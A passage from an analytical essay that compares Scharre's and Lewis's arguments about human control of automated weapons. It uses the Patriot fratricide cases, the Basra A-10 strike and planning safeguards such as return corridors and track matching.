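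The Pentagon has since revised the directive and issued a manual on operational testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The requirements above are as the Board described them in 2016, so the current wording may differ.

### Scharre: failures are inevitable, so keep someone who can stop them

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) draws its argument from sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". The theory concerns systems that are both complex, so their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, several valves, pumps and indicators failed or misled the operators within 13 seconds. The operators took two hours and twenty minutes to discover that one valve was stuck open.

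Scharre concludes that better design, testing and training make accidents in such systems rarer but can never eliminate them, and that nobody can reliably predict how often they will happen. He illustrates this with the Board's point about 41,000 flights and 60 batteries. But the Board's argument differs from Perrow's, because it would apply equally to a simple mechanical fault that engineers understood perfectly.

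Whether an "inevitable" failure is alarming depends on the time scale. If the probability of failure is one in 100 million per pairing of aircraft and battery, the chance of a shootdown is about 2 per cent in a war the size of Iraq's and 91 per cent over a hundred such wars. But if engineers keep reducing the risk, a shootdown may never happen. For example, if the expected number of shootdowns is 0.2 in the first war and halves with each war after that, the expected total over all future wars is 0.4, and the chance of at least one shootdown is 33 per cent.

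The Tornado shootdown is a weak example of an unforeseeable accident. Earlier tests and exercises had given warning of it, and Scharre considers the IFF failure and the crew's excessive trust preventable. The three safeguards that failed together (the computer, IFF and the crew) were not independent, as he describes them, because a missing IFF reply counted as a sign of a missile and the crew relied on what the computer showed them. The F/A-18 shootdown is a better example, especially if radar interference created a false missile.

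Scharre thinks the main reason to keep a person in control is to limit the damage after something goes wrong. He measures that damage by how dangerous the task is and how long the system runs before someone corrects it. As a hypothetical example, if a faulty system shot down one friendly flight in 700, and 1,400 flights passed each day, it would destroy two aircraft a day. An operator who stopped it within an hour of the first loss would probably prevent any more, but if nobody intervened for ten days, it would destroy about 20.

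Scharre concedes that people were involved in both Patriot shootdowns and prevented neither, but he argues that they prevented mass fratricide by quickly regaining control. The best support for this is the unnamed soldiers' story of the battery that examined the second F/A-18's flight data and held fire. But the lasting correction came only after the second shootdown, which happened ten days after the first.

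Scharre also argues that people vary enough that thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. The F/A-18 case shows the limits of this argument, because the people at two batteries and a command centre all accepted the same wrong output from their equipment.

He is also too optimistic about the repairs. In a footnote he writes that the problems behind the shootdowns "have since been corrected", but a year later Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software.

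### Lewis: people at the trigger fail too

Larry Lewis, an analyst of military operations, disputes the idea that a human decision to fire is a sufficient safeguard. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the Navy, published his report for the United Nations debate on autonomous weapons. The report collects cases in which people wrongly decided to fire. Mistaken identity accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan. In Iraq in 2003, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties.

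One of his cases involved no automatic classification. Near Basra on 28 March 2003, two American A-10 pilots saw orange objects on a convoy and wondered whether they were panels marking friendly vehicles. They asked their controller, who wrongly told them that no friendly forces were near. The pilots decided that the objects were rockets and attacked, killing a British soldier. Unlike the crew that shot down the Tornado, these pilots had questioned what they saw and checked with someone else.

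These figures show that human judgement fails, but not how often. They include only mistaken attacks, not the times when someone had doubts and held fire, which are rarely investigated. Comparing people with machines would require both numbers.

Lewis proposes a "safety net" of measures that begins long before anyone fires. From 2009, commanders in Afghanistan tried to reduce the number of decisions soldiers had to make under pressure. Before an operation, for example, they studied normal daily life in the area and placed snipers so that troops would have less need of heavy weapons. Lewis reports that civilian casualties fell with no apparent harm to the missions. Commanders changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which of them worked.

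He applies the same reasoning to the F/A-18 shootdown. Planners had placed Patriot batteries in the Karbala area but had not set up corridors for returning aircraft. An American E-3 radar aircraft was tracking the jets and had reported them as friendly, but Patriot classified them as unknown and did not match the two sets of tracks. The operators had not been monitoring the available information, and their training had not stressed doing so. Each of these was a chance to prevent the shootdown before the final seconds.

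Testing is the least developed part of the safety net. Lewis expects traditional tests to be unsuitable for systems that adapt over time, and calls for new approaches without saying what they should be. His other safeguards also need testing, since a planned corridor or data link may not work in a war. Several safeguards can fail together if they rely on the same link.

In *AI Safety*, Lewis (2019) urged the Navy to treat fratricide as a safety risk that someone is responsible for managing. He recommended regular experiments with people and machines working together, and a rigorous process for assessing the results. The Gettysburg shootdown five years later supports his advice, because the fleet commander admitted afterward that he had not assessed the strike group's total risk.

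Scharre and Lewis partly agree, since Scharre also wants better testing and training, and Lewis still considers human judgement essential. The Patriot record supports Lewis on preventing the first mistake, because having a person at the controls did not prevent it in either shootdown. The record gives Scharre some support on preventing the next mistake, but the evidence is weak because no Patriot battery operated without people who could intervene.

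### Which safeguards would have saved the F/A-18?

The two also give different accounts of what went wrong on 2 April. Lewis, citing his own 2005 study of combat identification in Iraq, writes that Patriot mistook the jet itself for a ballistic missile. Scharre gives the same account as Hawley, in which the missile was a false track, but he relies partly on correspondence with Hawley, so the two are not independent witnesses. The answer affects which safeguards could have worked:

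| Safeguard | If Patriot mislabelled the jet | If the missile was a false track |
|---|---|---|
| Matching tracks with the E-3 radar aircraft | Could have shown that the target was friendly | Little direct help, because the target was not the jet |
| A reliable IFF reply from the jet | Could have corrected the label | Little help, for the same reason |
| A separate order to fire | Could have given the crew time to check | Could have given the crew time to check |
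| Routes home outside the batteries' range | Could have kept the jet away | Could have kept the jet away |

A corridor that only tells crews where to expect friendly aircraft would not have helped against a false track, but a route that keeps aircraft out of range helps in both cases because it reduces exposure. If planners halve the number of times friendly aircraft come within range of a battery, and the remaining encounters are no more dangerous than before, they at least halve the expected number of shootdowns. They can do this without knowing how often or why the system fails.
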